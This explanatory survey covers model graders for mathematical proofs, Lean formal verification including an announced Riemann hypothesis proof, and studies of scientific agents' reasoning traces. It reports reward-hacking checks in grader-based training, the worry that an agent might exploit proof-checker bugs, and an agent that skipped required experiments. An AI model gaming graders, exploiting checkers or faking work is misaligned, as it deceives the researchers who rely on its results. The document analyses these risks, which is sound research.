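Ma and colleagues examined ProofGrader's errors by reading 50 proofs on which at least two of its five runs differed from the expert's mark by two points or more. ProofGrader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the layout of the marking scheme, or that set up an impressive framework such as a custom transformation, even when the central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as small omissions.

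A broken reduction is a typical case. The scheme for the polynomial problem allows 6 points to a proof that does everything except justify its first step, the reduction to degree k + 1. If the reduction is false, the rest of the proof proves a different theorem. An unjustified reduction and a false one can look much the same, so the grader has to work out which one the proof contains.

Under-marking was about as common as over-marking. ProofGrader sometimes penalised false starts in proofs that ended up correct, counted one flaw twice, or required a reason for every small step. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that, of two cheap models, Gemma-4-31B tended to mark too generously and DeepSeek-V4-Flash too harshly, so it combined them with a third in a majority vote.

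Human markers disagree with each other for different reasons than they disagree with models. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that pairs of human assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, while a model agreed with the assistants on only 63% to 67%. When two assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found the error but called it major where they called it minor, or penalised a shortcut that the course allowed. Another reader would help catch missed errors, but the model's disagreements call for clearer rules about what counts as a gap.

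### Training on proof grades

Developers now use proof grades as rewards, which makes the grader's accuracy more important. One way to improve a grader is to train it on expert labels. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the labels from the Open Proof Corpus, then tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 competitions and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions ended in the right number.

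| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs: share of accepted ones that were correct | 22.9% | 54.0% |
| Proofs: share of correct ones accepted | nearly 100% | 94.6% |
| Answer problems: share of accepted solutions with the right answer | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Answer problems: share of right-answer solutions accepted | 67.4% | 17.2% |

On proofs, the improvement is large. On the answer problems, the grader became much stricter but hardly better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. At least 37% of the solutions that the trained grader accepted were invalid, because they ended in a wrong number, which a valid derivation can't do. Mahdavi and colleagues think it had mostly learned to recognise the style of weak proofs, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better. They could find this out only by testing a process grader against an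 answer key.

#### A check on the checker

A grader can also give the right mark for the wrong reason. On one topic in *GTBench* (2026), a test of graduate-level graph theory, experts attributed most errors to invented claims, while a model grader attributed the same failures to a wrong method. If developers reward a grader only for its marks, its training does not favor correct reasons, and a model that uses wrong reasons to revise its proof will try to fix the wrong problem.

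*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a meta-verifier. As Moshkov and colleagues describe it, DeepSeek trained a generator to write proofs, a verifier to judge them, and a meta-verifier to judge whether the verifier's assessments are reliable. NVIDIA's team used the same three roles in its own training data. The verifier gives 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal error. Of about 415,000 training examples, 57% are for verification, 13% for meta-verification, and only 14% for writing a proof from scratch.

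The meta-verifier is also a learned grader, so it can make mistakes. A model trained on these examples was part of the system that gave too many marks on Problems 3 and 6.

#### Did the proofs improve, or only the grades?

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) describe training on proof grades in unusual detail. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO, using marks out of seven from a 20-billion-parameter grader as the reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem.

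GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a grader that is equally harsh on all of them does not affect the comparison. Qu and colleagues therefore subtracted each problem's average mark before comparing graders with human markers. On 438 human-marked solutions, five grader prompts had average errors between 1.21 and 1.57 points. The best prompt, with an error of 1.21, required the grader to follow the marking scheme but also to give credit for a different valid method. A similar prompt that presented the scheme as advice had an error of 1.43.

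| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

The first two columns show marks for proofs, and the last shows the share of final answers that are correct. Imitation accounts for nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench, while reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gain on ProofBench.

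The proof marks could have risen because the model had learned to write what its training grader rewards. Qu and colleagues used a different grader, Gemini 3 Pro, for the tests, which guards against tricks that work only on the training grader. Gemini 3 Pro is not fully independent, since it also wrote the marking schemes used in training. An experienced member of the team then read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking. The reader agreed with the automatic marks on most problems, though these were sometimes slightly generous. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO 2025 problem, in which the reader found an algebraic error and too many gaps.

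The ten-point rise on IMO-AnswerBench is the strongest evidence of real improvement. The model had no training on answer-only questions, and a persuasive style can't make a wrong answer correct. The rise shows that the model solved more problems, but not that the proofs behind the new answers were valid.

Aiming for rigour can also reduce the number of right answers. Qu and colleagues tried a procedure from DeepSeekMath-V2 in which the model repeatedly assesses and rewrites its solutions. It raised the small model's marks on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54%. On IMO-AnswerBench, however, the model's score fell from 66.3% to 58.3%, because it rejected solutions that took reasonable shortcuts and replaced them with ones that looked more rigorous but were less accurate. The same procedure raised a different model's score on IMO-AnswerBench from 61.5% to 69.8%.

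### Proofs that experts cannot read and graders cannot solve

All of these graders are still judged against experts. A good mathematician can find a false step without a reference solution and recognise a sound method that nobody expected. But reading proofs is slow. The Open Proof Corpus took 13 people four weeks, even with o4-mini pointing out possible problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues designed the work assuming that nobody could spend hours on one problem. Markers could decline a proof that was too complex or convoluted, so the results describe proofs that a competent person could follow fairly quickly.

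Research mathematics takes much longer to check. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang et al., 2026) cites mathematicians who worked with models in late 2025. One pair found that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were wrong, and another mathematician sometimes needed days to fill in details that GPT-5 had omitted. A new problem also has no reference solution or marking scheme, the materials that made ProofGrader accurate. A proof checker such as Lean can check the steps without an expert, but someone has to translate the argument into formal language first.

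Son and colleagues propose a way to compare candidate solutions without judging them directly. They take related questions whose answers are known, show a model the original problem with one candidate solution, and ask it to solve the related questions. The candidate's score is the model's average accuracy:

U(C) = (number of right answers to related questions) / (number of attempts)

In one example, the original problem asks for a number attached to a symmetry group of type D₈. The correct solution shows that this is the number of "left cells" in the group, which is 11,504. A wrong candidate solution also reaches the left cells, but it equates their number with the number of irreducible representations and gives 170. A related question asks for the same quantity in a group of type E₇. A model that copies the wrong candidate's method will probably get that question wrong too.

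To test the idea, Son and colleagues used 70 research-level problems and 122 variants written by university mathematicians. Each problem, with its variants and solutions, cost about $600. Each original problem had four correct and five incorrect model-written solutions, plus the expert's own. They compared the new score with direct grading by the same models, using 64 attempts for each method. With GPT-OSS-120B, the solution ranked first by the new score was correct 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for direct grading.

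The difference was larger for solutions by experts, who tend to write tersely. Direct grading by GPT-OSS-120B rated the expert's solution above the average wrong one 49% of the time, compared with 83% for the new method. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the direct grader had rated above average and the new method below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, 69% contained incorrect reasoning, and 31% relied on a cited result without deriving it or stating its conditions. This sample includes only cases where the new method did better, so it shows what kinds of wrong solutions a direct grader can overrate, but not how often it does so.

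The related questions must be the right difficulty. If they are too easy, the model solves them whatever candidate solution it is given, and if they are too hard, it fails regardless. On a set of easier, contest-level problems, direct grading chose a correct solution 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method. Models can write the related questions themselves, which would save much of the effort. In two tests with model-written questions, the new method again beat direct grading, but models also supplied the correctness labels.

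The method grades a process by its outcomes, much as Imran and Bulathwela's follow-up questions for pupils do. But the score measures whether a candidate solution's approach works on nearby questions, and an approach can work without a proof. A candidate that stated the correct rule for counting left cells but gave a faulty argument for it could help the model as much as a complete proof.

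## Proofs checked by computer

Experts and model graders overlook gaps in written proofs, but a proof checker tests every inference against fixed rules. The most popular formal language for this among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Translating a proof into Lean used to be the main obstacle, but AI models now do much of that work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use it to check their own papers.

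### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem and its proof:

```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement. Given any two propositions p and q, and a proof h of "p and q", the theorem provides a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof object, which pairs the second half of h, a proof of q, with the first half, a proof of p, in that order.

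A small program called the kernel works out what each part of the object proves and compares the result with the statement. If the author had left the two halves in their original order, the object would prove "p and q" instead of "q and p", and Lean would reject it.

People and models seldom write long proof objects directly. They write commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and Lean turns these into an object that may have thousands of parts. The kernel checks only the finished object, so a careless author or a faulty command can cause a proof to fail but cannot get an invalid one accepted.

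Lean will accept a proof by ordinary arithmetic that 16/64 equals 1/4, but not one that cancels the sixes. Cancelling them would need a general rule about dropping matching digits, which is false and therefore has no proof.

If the kernel works and a formal proof makes no improper assumptions, the chance g that invalid reasoning reaches the right result is zero. A pass then means that every step is valid, so outcome grading and process grading coincide. Unlike olympiad marking, the check gives no partial credit, so a proof that lacks one easy lemma fails just as nonsense does.

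### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest public test of this kind of checking came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function other than those at −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than six months. The files prove five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

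The next day, the developers and users of Lean and of Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified the proof of the original hypothesis. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
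- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

The first answer matters because an author who writes both the statement and the proof can choose a statement that is easier to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's version of the statement more than a year before the proof existed. Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.

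#### Who checked what

The communities' certificate doesn't mention the generalised hypothesis. The evidence for it comes from individual checks of all five theorems. The mathematicians Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published their checks in detail. Rubinstein also checked a shorter proof of the same theorems, which Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted on November 25. This proof has about 76,000 lines in its compact edition and 300,000 in a more readable one.

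| Who | Version | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mathlib communities, November 21 | 17 million lines | The original hypothesis: statement, compilation and proof, with several checkers |
| Sutherland (MIT), November 20 | 17 million lines | All five theorems: compilation, axioms, match with the intended statements, official kernel and three others |
| Rubinstein (University of Waterloo), November 21 | 17 million lines | All five theorems: compilation, axioms, official kernel and one other |
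| Rubinstein, November 26 | 76,000 lines | All five theorems: compilation, axioms, match with the original statements, six kernels |

Every completed check passed. Five files exceeded the default step limit of one kernel, lean4lean, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other kernels could not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. The last check in the table normally runs inside a software sandbox, which Rubinstein's computers did not allow. Sutherland's runs inside the sandbox gave the same result on the shorter proof.

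Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped to check its own proof. The results came from the kernels; relying on Claude's judgment instead would have been a serious weakness. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the work. Sutherland estimates that a full recheck needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. The fastest kernel took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

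### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Six weeks earlier, on October 6, OpenAI had released a much more varied set of proofs. The 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, reported progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

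OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Buzzard confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

The count is very weak evidence that formal checking works. All three withdrawals came from a single error. If code made no difference to reliability, that error would have had about a 55% chance of occurring in the manuscripts without code, because they were the majority. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that the kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

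A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release with accompanying code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive. OpenAI was not being deceptive, since it had described the code only as accompanying the papers, but a reader could easily take a "Lean" label to mean that the main theorem had been checked.

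In mid-November, people had still not answered all four of Buzzard's questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures. Even if every paper passed on all four, the results would apply only to the Lean files. The prose argument in a manuscript can be faulty even when the formal proof of the same theorem is sound.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, so a person has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting a, b and c to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0.

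If a theorem is mistranslated into a false formal statement, no proof of that statement can pass the checker, but a disproof can. Someone who asked a model to settle the theorem might then get a valid refutation of the wrong claim.

A less obvious version of this problem affects the extended Riemann hypothesis, which covers relatives of the zeta function called Dedekind zeta functions. An infinite series defines these functions in part of the complex plane, and mathematicians extend them to the rest by another method. Mathlib defines them using only the series. Where the series doesn't converge, Lean assigns it the value 0, because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. At s = 0.7, for example, Mathlib's function is 0, which looks like a zero with real part 0.7. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formally stated conjectures,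 leaves out the extended hypothesis for this reason.

Stating the generalised hypothesis that Alpöge proved requires similar care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the lines stating it are the release's own, while the line for the original hypothesis comes from Mathlib. The statement must exclude zeros with real part exactly 0, since some L-functions have infinitely many of them. For example, ζ(s)(1 − 2⁻ˢ) is zero at s = 2πi/ln 2, or about 9.06i. The release uses the strict inequality <, and replacing it with ≤ would have made the theorem false. Rubinstein also prints the five statements and explains why they express the intended hypotheses.

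#### Statements that few people can read

A Lean expert can judge a one-line statement about the zeta function fairly quickly, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib.

The company Axiom Math has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

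That is evidence against only some mistakes. If a definition left out one of the groups, the classification would be false and no proof would pass. If a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would become easier to prove and the kernel would accept it. So the proof protects least against errors that make a statement too weak, and a human reader still needs to check for those.

Writers can also overstate a result after the formal work is finished. In *The Footprint Moved*, Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

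### Assumptions and limits

A valid proof can also rest on an unjustified assumption. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, so a dishonest or confused author could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept every step. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`.

The remedy is an axiom audit, in which Lean lists every axiom that a theorem ultimately depends on. The five theorems in Alpöge's release depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are principles that mathematicians use routinely. One lets a proof choose an element from any collection that isn't empty, another treats logically equivalent propositions as equal, and the third is a technical rule about grouping equivalent objects.

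Other proofs openly make larger assumptions. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends Alpöge and Claude's method to many Dedekind zeta functions. The proof uses three results from the literature without reproving them, and the Lean code covers only the deduction of the main theorems from those results. A passed check means that the theorems hold if the three results are correct and the code states them correctly. Readers still rely on ordinary peer review for the three results themselves.

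#### Verified software

The same issues arise when people prove properties of software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs first, because no one can prove a security property of code that violates it.

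Some of these proofs cover only inputs up to a set size. One proof, for a library for RISC-V processors, establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input within the limit, including inputs no tester would think to try. It does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or other kinds of failure.

The theorem is still better than a high test score because its conditions define exactly where the guarantee holds, so users can reject inputs that are too long. A score of 99% on sample inputs gives no precise boundary between safe and unsafe use. The danger is that someone shortens the result to "Claude proved the library secure" and drops the conditions.

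### Errors in the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. AI agents became very good at finding them in 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator De Moura (2026) refers to two reports on kernel bugs from August alone. His team responded by strengthening the official kernel and adding four others to the standard release. A single command now rechecks a proof with all of them, inside a sandbox that protects the computer from malicious code.

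One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The argument is slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

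These two kernels are closely related, so their agreement alone would not be fully independent evidence. But nanoda, which has a separate author and code base, also accepted the Riemann proof. A false proof would have passed only if several different programs had bugs that let it through. Each kernel also applies exact rules, so a convincing style doesn't affect its result the way it can affect a model grader's.

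Some people also worried that an AI agent might look for a kernel bug when it couldn't find a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked. That is one developer's experience, and a successful exploit might go unnoticed, so the extra kernels are worthwhile even if nobody has needed them yet.

### Understanding and credit

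On November 22, KIberblick observed that nobody had yet understood the Riemann proof. The proof was already known to be correct, whereas mathematicians usually understand a proof before they are certain of it. Rubinstein began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems, and it reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean files for some of the missing parts.

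*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the code. Two kernels separately checked the part that derives the hypothesis from an estimate about sums over primes. The estimate itself is the difficult part. Readers can use this breakdown to see how the components depend on each other, but they still need to learn why the estimate is true.

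The kernel doesn't measure clarity, so it gives the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line proof the same result, although the second is more than 200 times shorter. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". He believes such theorems, but doesn't think he knows them until he has studied the proofs. Mathematicians have long relied on theorems they never checked, but now there may be no one, at least for a while, who can explain the argument.

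In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage. The classification of finite simple groups shows one way this could happen. If later work builds on definitions nobody has reviewed, people will have to trust a growing body of theorems whose exact meaning they don't know.

A passed check doesn't show who deserves credit either. Alpöge says that he guided the approach and that Claude outpaced him near the end, but any division of the work could have produced the same Lean files. The proof also draws on earlier published results, which Rubinstein's guide lists. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its 722 manuscripts, a choice that Friedman calls highly unusual in mathematics.

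On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil released a draft by Alessandro Masullo of a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI, in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months, and it looked good so far. Vakil had hoped to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it first. Formal checking could establish whether Masullo's argument works, but mathematicians would still have to decide how to credit work already under way when the AI proof appeared.

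### The same model without a checker

A formal proof is usually selected from many attempts, so its validity is little evidence of how often the model reasons correctly. Suppose that only 1% of a model's attempts at a theorem are valid. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a kernel checks each one, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof. If the same model made only one attempt at a similar problem without a checker, it would be wrong 99% of the time, and its user might have no way to tell.

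OpenAI's release gives a rough idea of how selective published results can be. The model had about 4,000 problems to try, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and the company published solutions or progress on 372, about 9%. This percentage doesn't measure how often the model's reasoning was valid, because some problems may be unsolvable by any current method and a sound attempt can end without a result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) adds that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, and that the release includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Ten summaries are too few to estimate how often the model made errors on the way to its results, or how often it detected them.

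## Studies of the working records of scientific agents

Most scientific research has no equivalent of a proof checker. An agent trying to identify an unknown compound or improve a chip design has to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results, often when nobody knows the right answer. Even if evaluators can score the final result, a good score may come from luck or a shortcut. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that skipped the experiments its task required. It predicted how a model's performance would grow with computing power without training models at different scales.

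Agents leave much better evidence of how they worked than human scientists do. A published paper usually describes the approach that worked, and even a careful lab notebook records only part of the reasoning. An agent's execution record can cover the whole run, including failed experiments.

### Turning records into graphs

The largest study of this kind so far is by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They built Corral, a framework of tasks and tools in eight scientific domains, and used it for more than 25,000 agent runs. In four domains the agent follows a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others it has to form and test hypotheses to identify the ions in a solution, work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, or infer a hidden network of resistors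 from measurements. The eighth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, falls in between.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which are software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and commands as one stream of text, while in the other it sends commands through a structured interface. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score on building models of catalyst surfaces, a procedural task. On the hardest ion problems, with 15 or more candidate ions, it scored at most 0.28 out of 1, and the other two models scored almost zero.

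To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate 626 of the ReAct traces in two passes. In the first pass, it labelled hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments about the evidence, and commitments to an answer. In the second, it linked these items, for example a test to its result, a result to a judgment, or a hypothesis to a revised version of it. Claude had to support every label and link with an exact quotation from the trace. A program then searched the graphs for patterns such as ignored evidence, meaning a result with no link to any later judgment or hypothesis.

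The program found that the agent ignored evidence in 68% of traces and left claims untested in 53%. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief. It revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

In one example of bad reasoning, an agent simulated the spectrum of a candidate molecule, an isopropyl ester. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer and blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation.

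### What the percentages count

"Evidence is ignored in 68% of traces" means that at least one result went unused in 68% of traces, not that agents ignored most of the evidence. If an agent had a 5% chance of ignoring each result, independently of the others, a trace with 20 results would have a 64% chance of containing at least one ignored result.

Some of the unused results probably didn't matter. The annotation instructions count every message a tool returns as evidence, so a confirmation that a file has been copied may count as ignored if the agent doesn't comment on it. That would help explain why the rate of ignored evidence is 82% in the procedural domains, which include the tasks agents did best, and only 60% in the domains that depend on testing hypotheses.

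The other two headline figures, 71% and 26%, have a similar problem. They are shares of all traces, including any in which a careful scientist would not have changed their mind because the first hypothesis was right or no contrary evidence appeared.

Several of the patterns are also defined by a missing link, so any link the annotator overlooks can be counted as a fault in the agent. The annotator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the traces in short windows, which makes it harder to connect a result with a much later judgment, and it was instructed to leave out a link if it was uncertain. Both choices would tend to raise the measured rates of ignored evidence, untested claims and unrevised beliefs.

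Three experts checked the model's annotations of 25 traces and accepted 95.7% of them. But they seem to have judged the labels and links the model proposed, which is a poor way to find the ones it missed. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, mostly because they all accepted nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067, so they hardly ever agreed on which annotations were wrong.

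Even the published example of ignored evidence is debatable. An agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules, including the correct one, and then tested structures one at a time. According to the annotation, the agent did not use the list. But before choosing a structure to simulate, the agent wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on its methyl esters.

#### Differences between the models

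Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated its own traces along with those of the other models. It doesn't seem to have been lenient towards itself on ignored evidence, where it has the worst rate of the three:

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever updated | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
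| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The most successful model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ignores evidence most often, which makes it hard to use ignored evidence to predict failure. This is probably because it makes more tool calls and so has more results to leave unused. GPT-OSS-120B may have a low rate partly because its runs often broke down. It produced malformed output in 41% of traces. On catalyst surfaces, it scored 0 with ReAct, the only scaffold in the annotated sample, and 1 with the structured interface.

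Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that stronger models know more and carry out procedures better but reason much as weaker ones do. If so, the structure of a trace can't explain why one model succeeds more often than another and would be a weak predictor of success. The table only partly supports this conclusion, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised hypotheses after contrary evidence three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. With three models, one of them hampered by formatting errors, it's hard to be confident either way.

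All three models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and more recent studies use agents built on models several generations newer. The percentages measure how common these habits were in those older models when run with simple scaffolds and a limit of 20 to 40 model calls per task.

### The model, the scaffold and "reasoning ability"

The study's abstract attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold. According to the body of the paper, the 41.4% belongs to something narrower, the model's "reasoning ability" in each domain. The researchers estimated this ability from 20 to 25 reasoning questions per domain, using a standard formula from educational testing:

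P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. A second statistical model predicted success on the agent tasks from these abilities.

So the best predictor of success in this study is an outcome grade, which comes from marking the answers to short questions and doesn't use the graphs of the agents' reasoning. But this isn't a strong argument for outcome grading, because the study had only three models, and any other measure that differed among them in the same way would have predicted success about as well.

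The 1.5% for scaffolds is also misleading, because it comes from a statistical model in which a scaffold has the same effect on every language model. In the raw scores, the effects vary widely. Switching from ReAct to the structured interface raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.05 to 0.78 on the easiest synthesis problems, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.46 to 0.22 on the middle level of ion problems. Opposite effects like these partly cancel in an average. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the reasoning, but they tested only two simple scaffolds, and no planners, separate reviewers or teams of agents.

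### Injected traces and repeated attempts

To test whether better context could help an agent reason well, Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier run, including its tool calls, and let a new agent continue from there. They varied whether the earlier run had succeeded or failed, and whether the new agent received only the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two.

On procedural tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise its success rate above normal, and steps from a failed run did little harm. On the spectra, ion and synthesis problems, success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole successful run, when most of the work was already done.

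According to the abstract, the faulty reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive near-complete successful trajectories. However, the experiment's results are success rates, which did rise with near-complete trajectories. Success rates don't establish whether the agents kept ignoring evidence after the injected steps.

The researchers calculated the probability that several attempts at a task all succeed. For the spectra and ion problems, it fell below 5% within four to six attempts. An agent that always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest would stay at 50% however often it tried, while an agent with a 50% chance on every problem would drop to 3% after five attempts. The steep fall suggests that the agent sometimes solved problems it couldn't solve reliably, and that one right answer was weak evidence that it would solve the same problem again. This measure doesn't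 show why the agent was unreliable.

### Scoring research without an answer key

Shi and colleagues measure how often an agent dealt with a contradicted idea when it had one, rather than how many traces contain a revised belief. This avoids one of the difficulties with Corral's percentages.

The study scored 119 existing agent runs on 12 tasks, with models as recent as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. In 91 runs, an agent had ten hours to improve a small language model on one of six tests. In 20, it optimised a chip design, and in eight it tried to beat a speed record for training a language model. The scoring method doesn't use a reference answer or the final score.

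A judge model first reads the record a few steps at a time. It extracts the agent's actions and statements, quoting each exactly, and code discards any quotation that isn't in the record. For questions that span several steps, such as whether a check tests a particular claim, the judge votes three times and the majority decides. Code then builds a graph and calculates the scores. A claim can come from text, but only the result of an executed action can support or contradict it.

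The experiment score is the average of two shares. One run contained 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the standing of a claim that the agent had written down, for example by being the first to contradict it. The agent also launched 62 experiments. For 30 of these it read the result, judged it, and didn't later withdraw that judgment. The score is

(33/59 + 30/62) / 2 ≈ (0.56 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.52

Evidence contradicted three of the agent's ideas in this run, and the agent dealt with all three. It still got no revision score, because the method requires at least five opportunities to revise. Two other scores measure whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen and whether it broke the rules of the evaluation.

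The experiment score is fairly stable. It changed by 0.05 on average when the same judge scored a record twice, while agents built on different models differed by 0.23. The evidence score is less stable. It changed by 0.16 when a different judge scored 12 chip-design records, and the average difference between agent models, measured on other tasks, was only 0.15. A ranking of models by evidence score could therefore depend on the judge.

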